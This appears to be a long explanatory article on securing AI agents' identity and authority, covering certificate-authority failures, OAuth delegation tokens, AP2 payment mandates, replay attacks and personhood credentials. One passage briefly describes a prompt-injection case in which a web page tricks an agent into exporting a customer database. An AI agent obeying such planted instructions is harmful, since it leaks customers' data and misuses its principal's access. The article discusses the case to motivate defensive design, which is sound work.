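Google's name appears in this record so often partly because Chrome has a built-in list of the keys accepted for Google's own domains and raises an alarm when it encounters any other. This check exposed the DigiNotar and TurkTrust certificates. In the CNNIC case, Langley warned that wrongly issued certificates for other sites probably existed too. In 2011, someone could have impersonated a company that doesn't make a browser, such as a flour mill, without anybody noticing. The known cases are therefore likely an undercount, especially of attacks on small companies.

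### One bad issuer is enough

DigiNotar's failure exposed Google even though Google had never been its customer, because browsers accept a certificate from any trusted authority for any domain. A domain owner can therefore choose a careful authority and still be harmed by another authority's mistakes. Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) makes this point with the case of live.fi, a domain that Microsoft used for webmail in Finland. Someone who had just a mailbox there obtained a certificate for the whole domain, only to show that it was possible.

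The risk grows with the number of issuers. Suppose there are n of them and each has a probability p of failing in a given year, independently of the others. One issuer gets through the year with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 100 issuers each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.5% in one year and 63% over ten. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the failure rate, and the number of issuers depends on whether one counts companies, roots or everyone who holds an intermediate certificate.

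Issuers also are not equally careful. If 99 of the 100 each have a 0.1% risk of failing in a given year and the last has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one failure that year rises from 9.5% to 14%. That one issuer adds about as much risk as fifty of the others. Failures are not independent either, as the signature on DigiNotar's server suggests. If issuers share software, resellers or attackers, a year with at least one failure may be less likely than the formula predicts, but several issuers may fail together.

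With five issuers, each with the same 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the yearly chance that at least one fails drops to 0.5%. Letting each issuer vouch only for certain names also reduces the damage. The chance that some issuer fails stays the same, but the mill has to worry only about issuers that can vouch for mill.example.

### What the repairs fix

Certificate Transparency, which Google began developing after DigiNotar, makes certificates public. The authority sends each new certificate to several logs, which are append-only public records. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject website certificates that don't come with promises from at least two logs. Each log also publishes a hash computed from all its entries. If a log's operator deleted or changed an entry, the log would no longer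 match its earlier hash, and anyone who had kept that hash could prove the log had been altered.

Public logging of certificates is the most valuable of the repairs, because outsiders no longer have to take an authority's word for what it has issued. Symantec's count of wrongly issued certificates rose from 23 to thousands only after Google searched the logs. But a log does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an entry helps only if somebody reads it. The Fina certificates went unnoticed in public logs for up to 18 months. Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells a monitoring service, admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them.

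A domain owner can also publish a CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record, which names the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Authorities have had to check these records since 2017. If a careless employee at another authority tries to issue a certificate for the domain, that authority's software will usually block it, but an intruder who controls the software can skip the check. Dana's agent can't use the record to catch a wrongly issued certificate afterwards, because the record may have changed since the certificate was issued. CAA records also apply only to domain names, not to bare network addresses such as 1.1.1.1.

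The check of domain control is another weakness. Someone who diverts traffic near the authority may be able to answer in the domain owner's place. Authorities must now repeat the check from several distant points on the network, at least four since June 2026 and five from 15 December. An attacker would have to fool the checks from most of these points at once. The extra checks don't stop someone who has taken over the mill's website or its account with a domain registrar, because the answer is then the same from everywhere.

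Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a mistake can last. DigiNotar's false google.com certificate was 50 days old when the company revoked it. Under the 47-day limit planned for 2029, it would have expired three days earlier, after most of the interception had taken place. A shorter lifetime would help more in a case like TurkTrust's, where a certificate went unnoticed for over a year, but that was an intermediate certificate, and the 47-day limit covers website certificates, not intermediates.

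Revocation should be faster, but it works only if relying parties learn of it. In 2011 a browser could query the authority for a certificate's status. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number missing from its records, so false certificates that weren't recorded there passed the check. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate not on a list of genuine ones. Browsers also tended to accept a certificate if they received no response, and an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the response too. Chrome and Firefox now download compact lists of revoked certificates in advance.

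Browser makers can also remove an issuer altogether. This protects users from its further mistakes but affects all its honest customers. Even DigiNotar's certificates did not all go out of use at once. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that those for the Dutch tax administration remained in use after November 2011, with extra precautions.

When browser makers stop trusting a larger authority, they usually keep accepting its old certificates and reject new ones, which requires a reliable date of issue. Mozilla refused CNNIC certificates dated on or after 1 April 2015. It noted that CNNIC writes the date itself, so it asked CNNIC for a list of existing certificates to help it spot backdated ones. In 2016 Mozilla found that another Chinese authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. When Chrome dropped Entrust, it relied on the dates in the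 logs' signed promises, which Entrust could not alter.

All these repairs assume that nobody can forge the authority's signature. With RSA, a widely used signature method, anyone who can factor a large number in the public key can work out the private key. The public record for factoring such numbers rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 896 bits in September 2026. Cryptographers generally consider 1,024-bit keys, once standard, too weak.

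Public authorities must use at least 2,048 bits for website certificates. By the usual rough formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much as the 896-bit one. The certificate for mill.example is therefore safe from this method for now. Private roots are a bigger worry, because companies sometimes leave them in place for decades and no browser maker inspects them. Someone who factors the key of such a root can issue false certificates that pass every check, without a break-in or log entry that could reveal the attack.

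### Who would police issuers for agents?

The browser makers took on this job because their software runs on nearly every relying party's computer and they can change what it trusts within days. They do much of the work in public, so that outsiders such as the poster of the Fina report can contribute.

Agents usually connect through a programming library, without a browser's certificate checks. The library takes its roots from the operating system or from a copy of Mozilla's list. A plain copy includes the roots but not conditions such as the cut-off date for CNNIC. Most libraries also don't require evidence that a certificate was submitted to a transparency log, and many don't check revocation unless the programmer turns that check on. Dana's agent may therefore accept a certificate for the mill that Chrome would refuse on Dana's laptop. The mill has to police any private roots itself.

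NIST, the US standards institute, is working on agent identity, for now mostly for agents inside one organisation. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents. NIST also asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The project will at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as Dana's agent from the mill's point of view. Starting with internal agents is sensible because a company controls both ends of its internal connections, but it postpones the harder problem of authenticating agents from outside.

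The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on those responses in an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which warns against giving agents a person's password or a key that never expires. The post describes consumer agents as more difficult than corporate ones because businesses have little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. In September NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a follow-up to the August post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST can describe good practice, which American agencies tend to follow, but it does not keep a list of approved issuers from which it could remove one.

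Other proposals would set up a registry for agents. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from May, copies the structure of the domain-name system. A governance authority would accredit registry operators, which keep the databases, and competing registrars, which enrol agents. Where possible, each identity would depend on a key built into a physical security chip, and one chip could support only one identity in a shared namespace. That would make it expensive to create thousands of fake agents, but creating two or three would still cost little.

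Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Identities are permanent, and other services judge how agents behave. The governance authority, which does not exist yet, would still have to police the registrars. The draft recommends that it represent many stakeholders so that no single organisation can capture it, but leaves its charter and membership to its founders. Drake works for 1id.com, which the draft uses as an example of an issuer, and the rules would let such a company bid for the central database later.

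Until the authority exists, any company with a domain could issue identities under its own name. This solves part of the weakest-link problem, because a careless issuer could vouch only for its own agents. But a relying party confirms that the issuer controls its domain by fetching a file over TLS. An impostor who obtained a false website certificate and diverted traffic could still pose as the issuer, so the registry remains exposed to failures by web certificate authorities.

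Agent registries can keep transparency logs too. GoDaddy's Agent Name Service, which ties agents to domain names, has one. Orderly could watch such a log to find out whether somebody had registered an agent under its name. Logging would be less useful for credentials issued to an agent for a single task, because there could be millions of them a day and publishing them would reveal a good deal about Orderly's customers.

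Payment companies are building something closer to the browsers' system of approval. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a Know-Your-Agent framework meant to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted agents. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that each participant will keep its own approval and risk checks. The three will work through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. They had only begun to collaborate, so it is unclear how much one network will rely on another's approval. If Visa accepted every agent Ant had approved, it would also accept any that Ant had approved by mistake, but if it repeated all the checks, a developer such as Orderly would gain little from Ant's approval.

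The case for a few central issuers is strong in some ways. With fewer issuers, there are fewer that can fail and fewer for the mill to assess. A payment network can also cut off a fraudulent agent everywhere at once, and it stands to lose money if an agent it approved steals, whereas DigiNotar's mistake mainly harmed people who had never heard of the company.

The objection is that whoever decides which agents count as trustworthy also decides who may do business. Orderly might have to pay for approval, or wait for it while a competitor owned by the registry is approved first. Even designs that let everyone issue their own identifiers can include a single global layer that enforces policy and ends sessions, and whoever controls that layer is again a gatekeeper.

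The browser makers faced this complaint too. Wang (2015), who ran WoSign, asked on an industry mailing list why CNNIC had lost its trusted status when Comodo and TurkTrust, which had also issued false certificates for Google, had kept theirs. Ryan Sleevi of Google replied that the circumstances of the CNNIC case were unique and referred him to Mozilla's long published analysis. Wang had an interest in the matter, and his own company's backdating came out the following year, but his question was fair. CNNIC had knowingly given unlimited power to issue certificates to a company that was not fit to hold it. That is arguably worse than TurkTrust's mistake, though TurkTrust's went unnoticed for far longer. The browser makers could at least point to a published analysis that anyone could dispute. The payment companies have not yet announced anything similar for agents they turn down.

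Excluding an authority can also harm the websites that rely on it. A reader commenting on Google's post about TurkTrust argued that few authorities accepted customers from Iran and Syria because of sanctions, so removing TurkTrust might drive their websites to a national authority that the reader considered completely compromised. An agent registry operating under one country's law would raise the same problem for foreign customers.

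How easily people can leave an issuer also matters. When Chrome dropped Symantec, websites could buy certificates elsewhere, and Google did not depend on Symantec for its income. No such outsider can drop a payment network that runs the directory, approves the agents and processes the payments. If the mill finds Visa's approvals too lax, it can refuse the agents in Visa's directory, but it loses their orders.

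## How delegation credentials name the party an agent acts for

A genuine certificate for Orderly gives the mill no evidence that Dana wants any flour. Dana could provide some evidence by giving the agent her own login for the mill's shop, but this is the impersonation that South wants to replace with delegation. Sharing a login also makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's access to a customer database. A web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list, and every log shows a legitimate export by the employee.

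The login also gives the agent too much power. The agent can change the bakery's delivery address or order flour for 4,000 euros, and the mill can't block it without blocking Dana too. Under delegation, the agent presents a credential that names both Dana and itself. The mill can then bill Dana, hold the agent to her limits and, if the agent misbehaves, refuse it while still serving her.

### Three tokens for one errand

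South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out an early design of this kind. It builds on OpenID Connect, the login standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three tokens, which are short signed records:

- The user ID token identifies Dana. Her login provider signs it, as in any ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it is able to do.
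- The delegation token carries Dana's own signature. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether she has withdrawn it. It also contains hashes of the other two tokens.

Dana registers the agent with her login provider and then signs the delegation token. The mill's agent later checks all three signatures and compares the hashes, so nobody can attach Dana's permission to a different agent, or the agent to a different customer.

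A credential's description of an agent can matter as much as the agent's name. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal is designed for users who can watch a specialist's video assessment, but the agent produces a diagnosis from the written notes alone. If the agent's token had listed its limitations, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

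Dana's own signature is better evidence than a statement by Orderly, but she needs a signing key to produce it. Ordinary login services don't give users a key for this purpose, which is a serious obstacle for a design meant to work with existing logins.

It is also hard to turn "buy some flour" into something a computer can enforce. South and colleagues distinguish the task an agent may perform from the resources it may use. They consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to rely on alone, and would have ordinary software enforce fixed rules that limit resources, such as which services the agent can reach. A language model could translate Dana's instruction into such rules, but she would review them before they took effect. Fixed rules still hold if somebody tricks the agent's model, though they are clumsy for open-ended tasks.

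### Dana's order as an OAuth token

In most OAuth systems a server signs the permission instead of the user, and a single token can name both parties. The standard for this, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), dates from 2020. Suppose that at nine in the morning Dana tells a login service, login.example, that Orderly's agent may spend up to 400 euros on flour within 24 hours. At ten, having chosen the mill, the agent sends the service a token that represents Dana and a credential that identifies itself. If the service's rules allow the combination, it returns a new token like this one:

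| Field | Value | What the mill's agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | login.example | Checks that it accepts this issuer and that the signature is the issuer's |
| `sub` (subject) | Dana's account | Decides whom to bill |
| `act` (actor) | orderly.example/buyer/7f3 | Records which agent is acting for her |
| `aud` (audience) | mill.example | Rejects the token if it is meant for another mill |
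| `scope` | Place orders | Rejects other actions, such as a change of address |
| `authorization_details` | Flour, at most 400 euros | Compares the order with the limit |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:10 today | Rejects the token after that time |
| `cnf` (key binding) | Hash of the agent's public key | Demands a fresh signature from the matching private key |

If the service leaves out the `act` field, the result is impersonation, which the standard also allows. The token expires after ten minutes, but Dana's permission lasts until the next morning, so the service stores the permission and issues new short-lived tokens as the agent needs them.

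Key binding would stop the café's agent from using Dana's permission only if Orderly gave each agent its own key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), OAuth's usual method of key binding, the agent signs the request's method and address, the time and a unique number. The signature does not protect the price, which is in the request body.

Everything in the token except the proof of possession is the issuer's statement, so it matters who the issuer is. If the mill runs login.example, Dana has approved the agent on the mill's own site. That is strong evidence, but she needs an account with every mill. If Orderly runs it, she needs no such accounts, but the mill has only Orderly's word that she approved anything. An independent login service avoids both problems if the mill trusts it and if it asked Dana about this particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025)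 proposed a parameter, `requested_actor`, that the software asking for consent uses to identify the agent. The draft expired in February 2026. Confirming that Dana's account belongs to a real person requires a separate check.

### Hiring a subagent

Suppose that Orderly's agent, having agreed on 390 euros, passes the order to a subagent. The subagent in turn asks a haulier's agent to book a delivery slot at the mill. Each should receive only the authority its own job requires:

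| Holder | Permitted action | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly's agent | Buy flour from any mill | 400 euros | 9:00 tomorrow |
| Orderly's subagent | Order flour from mill.example | 390 euros | 11:00 today |
| Haulier's agent | Book a slot for that order | 0 euros | 10:30 today |

No holder should be able to pass on an action, an amount or a period that it doesn't have itself. That rule is necessary, but it isn't enough to protect Dana's money. If Orderly's agent sends two subagents to two different mills with a limit of 400 euros each, neither limit exceeds Dana's, but together the subagents can spend 800. Somebody has to keep a running total so that the amount spent plus all outstanding limits never exceeds 400 euros.

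When the haulier's agent contacts the mill, it presents a token that the issuer has exchanged twice. The mill can verify that an accepted issuer signed the token, that the issuer names Dana as the subject, and that the haulier's agent holds the right key. The `act` field can also list the earlier agents in nested form, but under RFC 8693 those names are informational only, and the mill is not to base access decisions on them.

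The mill can't verify that either of Orderly's agents agreed to the handover, because the token contains only the last holder's key. It also can't check whether each step narrowed Dana's permission, because the token contains only the final permission. It has to trust that the issuer compared the permissions at each step.

Several individual IETF drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the `act` field captures only each actor's identity. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) would add a signed receipt for every step, recording which issuer added which agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six variants that differ in whether the recipient sees the whole chain, part of it, or only the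 current agent. Full disclosure helps the mill investigate a bad order, but it also shows the mill which subcontractors Orderly uses.

A different technique builds the narrowing into the credential. A macaroon, a format that Google researchers published in 2014, starts with a value computed from a secret key K and an identifier. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition, such as "at most 390 euros", and compute a new value from the old one:

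s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition 1), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, condition 2)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a key as input. Orderly's agent gives its subagent s₁ but not s₀. Since nobody can feasibly compute s₀ from s₁, the subagent can add conditions but can't remove any. The issuer doesn't have to take part when conditions are added. However, checking a macaroon requires K, so the mill can check only the macaroons it issued itself and must rely on somebody who holds K to check any others.

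*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that such cryptography stops delegated authority from growing, but that a language model may have chosen the initial scope. If the model mistakenly gave the haulier's agent permission to cancel orders as well as schedule them, every later check would accept the cancellations as authorized.

### Consent to a particular purchase

Dana's OAuth token permits any flour order up to 400 euros. A payment protocol can tie her consent more closely to one basket, seller and price. Google announced one such protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google published version 0.2 on 28 April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

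AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Each can be "open", with conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", for one finished order. If Dana is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she is busy baking, the flour order goes as follows:

1. Orderly's agent drafts an open checkout mandate with acceptable products, quantities and sellers, and an open payment mandate with the 400-euro limit. Both have an expiry time.
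2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows Dana the terms. Once she approves, it signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key.
3. The agent negotiates, and the mill signs a checkout for flour at 390 euros.
4. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that checkout.
5. Dana's wallet, or whichever service holds her card details, compares the payment mandate with her limit and releases a payment token for this purchase.
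6. The mill compares the checkout mandate with its own checkout and with Dana's conditions. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate, and the mill and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the agent adds a bag of yeast, the order fails at the last step because the total quantity in the basket must match the quantities in Dana's mandate. This precision can be awkward because the standard condition identifies goods by product number, so somebody must know the mill's numbers before Dana signs. However, the protocol lets others define looser conditions.

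Separating the two mandates also protects Dana's bargaining position. The OAuth token above shows the mill that she would pay 400 euros, so its selling agent has little reason to accept 390. In AP2 the limit is in the payment mandate, which the mill doesn't see unless it processes its own payments. *AP2 Mandates*, the instructions for using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shops, adds that the buyer's signature covers the seller's signature on the checkout. Dana can therefore show the mill's signature on the agreed price if the mill later claims a higher one.

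Whether the mandate proves Dana's consent depends on whose key signed it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows Dana to sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the company that provides the agent to sign in her place. The worked examples use the provider's key, labelled "agent-provider-key-1". A mandate signed this way shows that Orderly vouches for Dana's approval, but a dishonest Orderly could do that without asking her.

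The documentation also defines the payment limit inconsistently, as a whole number of cents in the definition but as 100.50 in the short example. If one side's software followed the definition and the other's followed the example, their values for Dana's limit would differ by a factor of a hundred.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, announced on 29 September 2025, is simpler. *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026) describes it as connecting a chat assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to one payment system, Stripe's. Dana would confirm the purchase in the chat, and the shop would receive a payment token restricted to that seller, an amount and a period. The restriction limits what a thief could do with the token, but the shop has to trust the assistant's operator that Dana confirmed the purchase. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, focuses on evidence for disputes.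 It links the cardholder's identity, the instruction and the resulting purchase in one tamper-evident record and shows each party only the parts it needs. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, the industry will have incompatible payment schemes that differ in meaning and in security.

AP2 explicitly leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later, so Dana's agent does not yet have a standard way to pass her mandate to a subagent along with her order.

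### Using the same permission twice

When Orderly's server crashed and restarted in the earlier example, two copies of the agent each bought flour for 390 euros. A signature check doesn't prevent this, because Dana's permission is genuine both times. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, examined AP2 for such problems in February, before version 0.2. It found that the protocol did not require anyone to record that a mandate had been used, or to check strictly, at the moment of payment, that the mandate belonged to that seller and task. Agents routinely retry failed requests, so the lack of a record can cause a double purchase even without an attacker. Someone with access to a company's debugging logs could also find a valid mandate there and reuse it.

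Their remedy is a checkpoint in front of the seller or payment processor. The signed mandate contains a hash of its intended context:

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The sign ‖ means that the items are joined. The checkpoint recomputes the hash from the request it receives and rejects the request if the two hashes differ. The mandate also contains a nonce, which the checkpoint records on first use. It looks up and records the nonce in one indivisible operation, so if two copies of the agent arrive at the same time, only one gets through.

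In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. Adding the nonce alone stopped only repeated use in the same context, adding the hash alone stopped only mandates redirected to another context, and adding both stopped every attack. This follows almost directly from the design, since the simulated attacks were the ones that the added checks define. The timings are more informative. At 10,000 requests a second, a full check took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 for the signature.

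The memory estimate is too optimistic. Lan and colleagues report a peak of about 12 megabytes and conclude that storage stops growing as the nonces' lifetime increases. But each run lasted only ten seconds, so the checkpoint never held more than 100,000 nonces, at roughly 120 bytes each. At the same rate, keeping nonces for 60 seconds would take about 72 megabytes, and for the 24 hours of Dana's permission about 100 gigabytes. A payment network can store that much, but a mill might prefer to leave the job to a payment network.

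Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses much of the second gap. A closed payment mandate names the seller and contains the hash of one checkout, and the mill must compare that hash with its latest checkout. The protection against double purchases is weaker. Orderly's agent must not present another mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, but the wallet, the network and the payment processor may choose whether to reject overlapping mandates. Preventing a double purchase therefore depends mainly on the agent, the same software that crashed. If the restarted copy has lost its records, it can break the rule unknowingly, and a dishonest operator can break it deliberately.

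### Old consent and shared agents

If Dana signs a permission at nine for an agent to buy flour and her oven breaks at noon, the permission still verifies even though she no longer wants the flour. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper on a product of their company ChainIT, note that this problem predates agents. A finance director can hold a delegation that the company has since changed, and two simultaneous payments can both pass a limit because both are checked against the same balance. Their system checks the current authority at the moment of payment, reserves the amount, and issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. Someone must still keep the record of current authority up to date, and Dana may forget to report that her oven is broken.

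Asking Dana again just before the purchase would help, and AP2 lets the mill or the wallet require it. But South expects people to receive thousands of such requests as agents multiply and to start approving them by reflex. The sensible compromise is to ask Dana about large or unusual purchases and let her earlier permission cover the rest, which leaves her with the risk of a few unwanted sacks.

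An agent that serves several principals is a harder case. Suppose Orderly combines Dana's order with the café's into a single 780-euro order to get a bulk discount. Each customer has allowed 400 euros, so neither permission alone covers the order, and the OAuth token can name only one subject. The agent could present two tokens and a rule for dividing the bill, but the mill would need software that can process the combination. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared by several people, who may have different levels of permission.

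### Chains that cross companies

The haulier's agent may get its credentials from a server that has no record of Dana. In identity chaining, a design the OAuth group has adopted, an agent first asks its own company's server for a signed statement addressed to the other company's server. The second server exchanges the statement for a token that works in its own systems. Each server has to trust only its neighbour, so the mill may be relying on companies it has never assessed. If one of them mistakes the café for the bakery, the next will unknowingly repeat the error in what it signs.

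The servers must also agree on what the permissions mean. At Orderly, "manage delivery" might mean choosing a time, while at the haulier it includes changing the address. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls for restrictions to keep their meaning as they pass from one system to another, which a valid signature does not ensure. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), an individual draft from Alibaba, tries to combine several OAuth extensions for such cases, including ones that cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps.

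Longer chains also reveal more about the principal. Flanagan compares visiting a few airlines' websites with instructing an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. She points out that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The haulier, for example, needs to know that the delivery booking is genuine, but not that Dana is short of money this week.

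### Withdrawing authority from every agent

If Dana cancels at 10:05, the login service stops issuing tokens, but the agent's existing token remains valid until 10:10 because the mill can check its signature without contacting the service. The haulier's token would still work until 10:30 and the subagent's until 11:00. These are separate tokens, possibly from separate issuers, and withdrawing permission doesn't change a token that has already been signed.

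Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but require more frequent renewals. The mill could also check every token with the issuer, but an outage at the issuer would then stop the mill's sales. If each company in a chain updates from the previous one every five minutes, a revocation can take up to 15 minutes to travel three steps. Macaroons are easier to revoke together because all the copies derive from one identifier, which the mill can block, but cutting off a single subagent requires more bookkeeping.

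An agent that serves several parties should sometimes keep its access when one of them cancels. If the haulier's agent serves both Dana and the café, Dana's cancellation should not end the café's delivery. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that records delegations as a network and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. This works only if somebody knows the whole network, which companies may not want to disclose.

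Two individual IETF drafts include revocation across delegation chains. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (2026) combines online checks with "cascade revocation", which also withdraws any authority that an agent has passed on. *AAP* (2026) would limit how long a revocation takes to spread between organisations. The mill could use that limit to decide how long to wait before loading the lorry. Neither draft can undo an order that the mill has already delivered.

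### Are the existing standards enough?

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues consider existing standards largely sufficient for agents, and they have a good case where a few parties know each other. Token exchange has been available since 2020, but Darinor says most agent systems still don't use it. If existing standards are sufficient, the urgent task is to get companies to adopt them. South agrees that OAuth works well when one organisation controls all the systems and the user is present, but finds it less suited to agents that cross company boundaries or act much later.

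For Dana's order, the token in the table is enough as long as Orderly's agent deals with the mill directly and the mill trusts the issuer. Once a haulier's agent is also involved, the existing standards can express the chain of delegation but don't let the mill verify all of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that these standards represent the actor inconsistently across different kinds of token. The number of competing drafts supports this complaint but also suggests that their authors don't agree on a solution.

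The IETF's OAuth group is examining its older assumptions. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of online meetings in September and October. The 14 September meeting was about binding tokens to keys through HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that Web Bot Auth uses. Unlike DPoP, these signatures can cover the body of a request, including terms such as the price. In November the IETF held an exploratory session in San Francisco, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), on how to trace delegation between agents.

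The group's latest step is more modest. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026) asked its members in *Cal for adoption* whether to take on a draft that would let an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP. That would make stolen tokens less useful, but the mill would learn nothing more about the agents that handled Dana's order before the final agent.

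## Tying a credential to a real person without exposing that person

Dana's delegation token is only as reliable as the identity check, called identity proofing, that the login service made when someone opened her account. If a stranger opened it in her name, the mill will bill Dana for flour the stranger ordered.

### What each check rules out

| Check at sign-up | What it shows | What it leaves open |
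|---|---|---|
| Email address | Somebody reads mail sent there | One person with a hundred free mailboxes |
| Phone number | Somebody can receive a code on it | A rented or virtual number |
| Payment card | A card issuer accepts the card | A virtual or stolen card |
| Photo of a document plus a selfie | A face matches what looks like a real document | AI-generated images, or photos bought from the document's owner |
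| Document checked in person | The document appears genuine and fits the applicant | A good forgery, or an owner who later hands over the account |
| Government wallet | The state has identified the wallet's holder | A holder who approves requests for somebody else |

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses and phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people. Selfie checks were also weak by then, because AI tools could produce a realistic picture of a person holding a driving licence. Services that query official records catch some forged licences, but the American one the paper cites did not compare the applicant's face with the photo on record.

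NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, define three levels of identity proofing. At the lowest, the service checks the applicant's details against a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. The middle level requires more evidence and a stricter comparison. The highest requires an on-site session with trained staff, who also record a biometric such as a fingerprint. A confirmed email address doesn't meet even the lowest level.

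Stricter identity proofing does little to stop real people from letting others use their identity. Adler and colleagues note that fraudsters can buy photos of people holding up their own passports. A baker who is short of money could also pass an in-person check honestly and then sell the account, and every later login would look normal. Sometimes people share access innocently, as when Dana's brother orders from her phone while she is at the oven.

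Prices give some idea of how little it costs to defeat the weaker checks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who tracked the market for a year up to July 2025, found that renting a phone number to receive a sign-up code cost on average about 26 US cents in the United States and 10 in Britain, but nearly five dollars in Japan. If the mill offers 20 euros off a first order, the discount would pay for about two hundred British numbers. Adler and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate of 4.8 to 128.1 million dollars a year for the whole trade in illicit accounts. The upper figure is about 27 times the lower, so the estimate is a rough guide at best.

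None of these numbers measures how often a stranger gets through a document check. Companies that sell these checks publish fraud rates, but those rates count only the attempts the companies caught.

### Proving that somebody is a person without showing who

The mill can give Dana the discount without knowing who she is, as long as it knows she hasn't had it before. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential for this kind of case. The issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can then prove to a website that she has one without revealing which. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

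The paper leaves the choice of cryptography open. One common construction works like this:

1. Dana shows the issuer some evidence with an offline component, such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before.
2. Her phone picks a long random secret s and sends the issuer only its hash, c = H(s). The issuer adds c to a list of valid credentials.
3. When the mill asks for proof, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the mill's name: p = H(s ‖ mill.example).
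4. The phone sends p with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the mill that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the phone holds a secret whose hash is on the list, and that p comes from the same secret.

If Dana comes back for a second discount, her phone produces the same p, and the mill refuses the request. At another mill she has a different pseudonym, and the two mills can't match the pseudonyms. The issuer knows Dana's name and c, but it can't compute p without s, so it can't trace her even if it pools its records with both mills.

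Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so if the mill accepts four issuers, Dana can pose as four new customers, though no longer as twelve. Adler and colleagues still want several issuers, because a sole issuer could shut people out or misuse what it knows about them. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme based only on passports and national ID cards would exclude them.

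The same pseudonym could also connect several agents to one principal. Suppose Dana sends the mill six agents, five of which offer 250 euros to make the sixth's offer of 300 look generous. If every agent has to show her pseudonym, the mill can see that all six offers come from one person. It can also suspend her if she does nothing about an agent that causes trouble.

People can still lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues call for expiry dates or regular rechecks. If a service lets one credential verify unlimited accounts, they expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the account to a bot. Delegation probably makes lending harder to spot, because it is normal for an agent to work at three in the morning from a distant data centre, whether Dana asked it to buy flour or a stranger paid her to register it.

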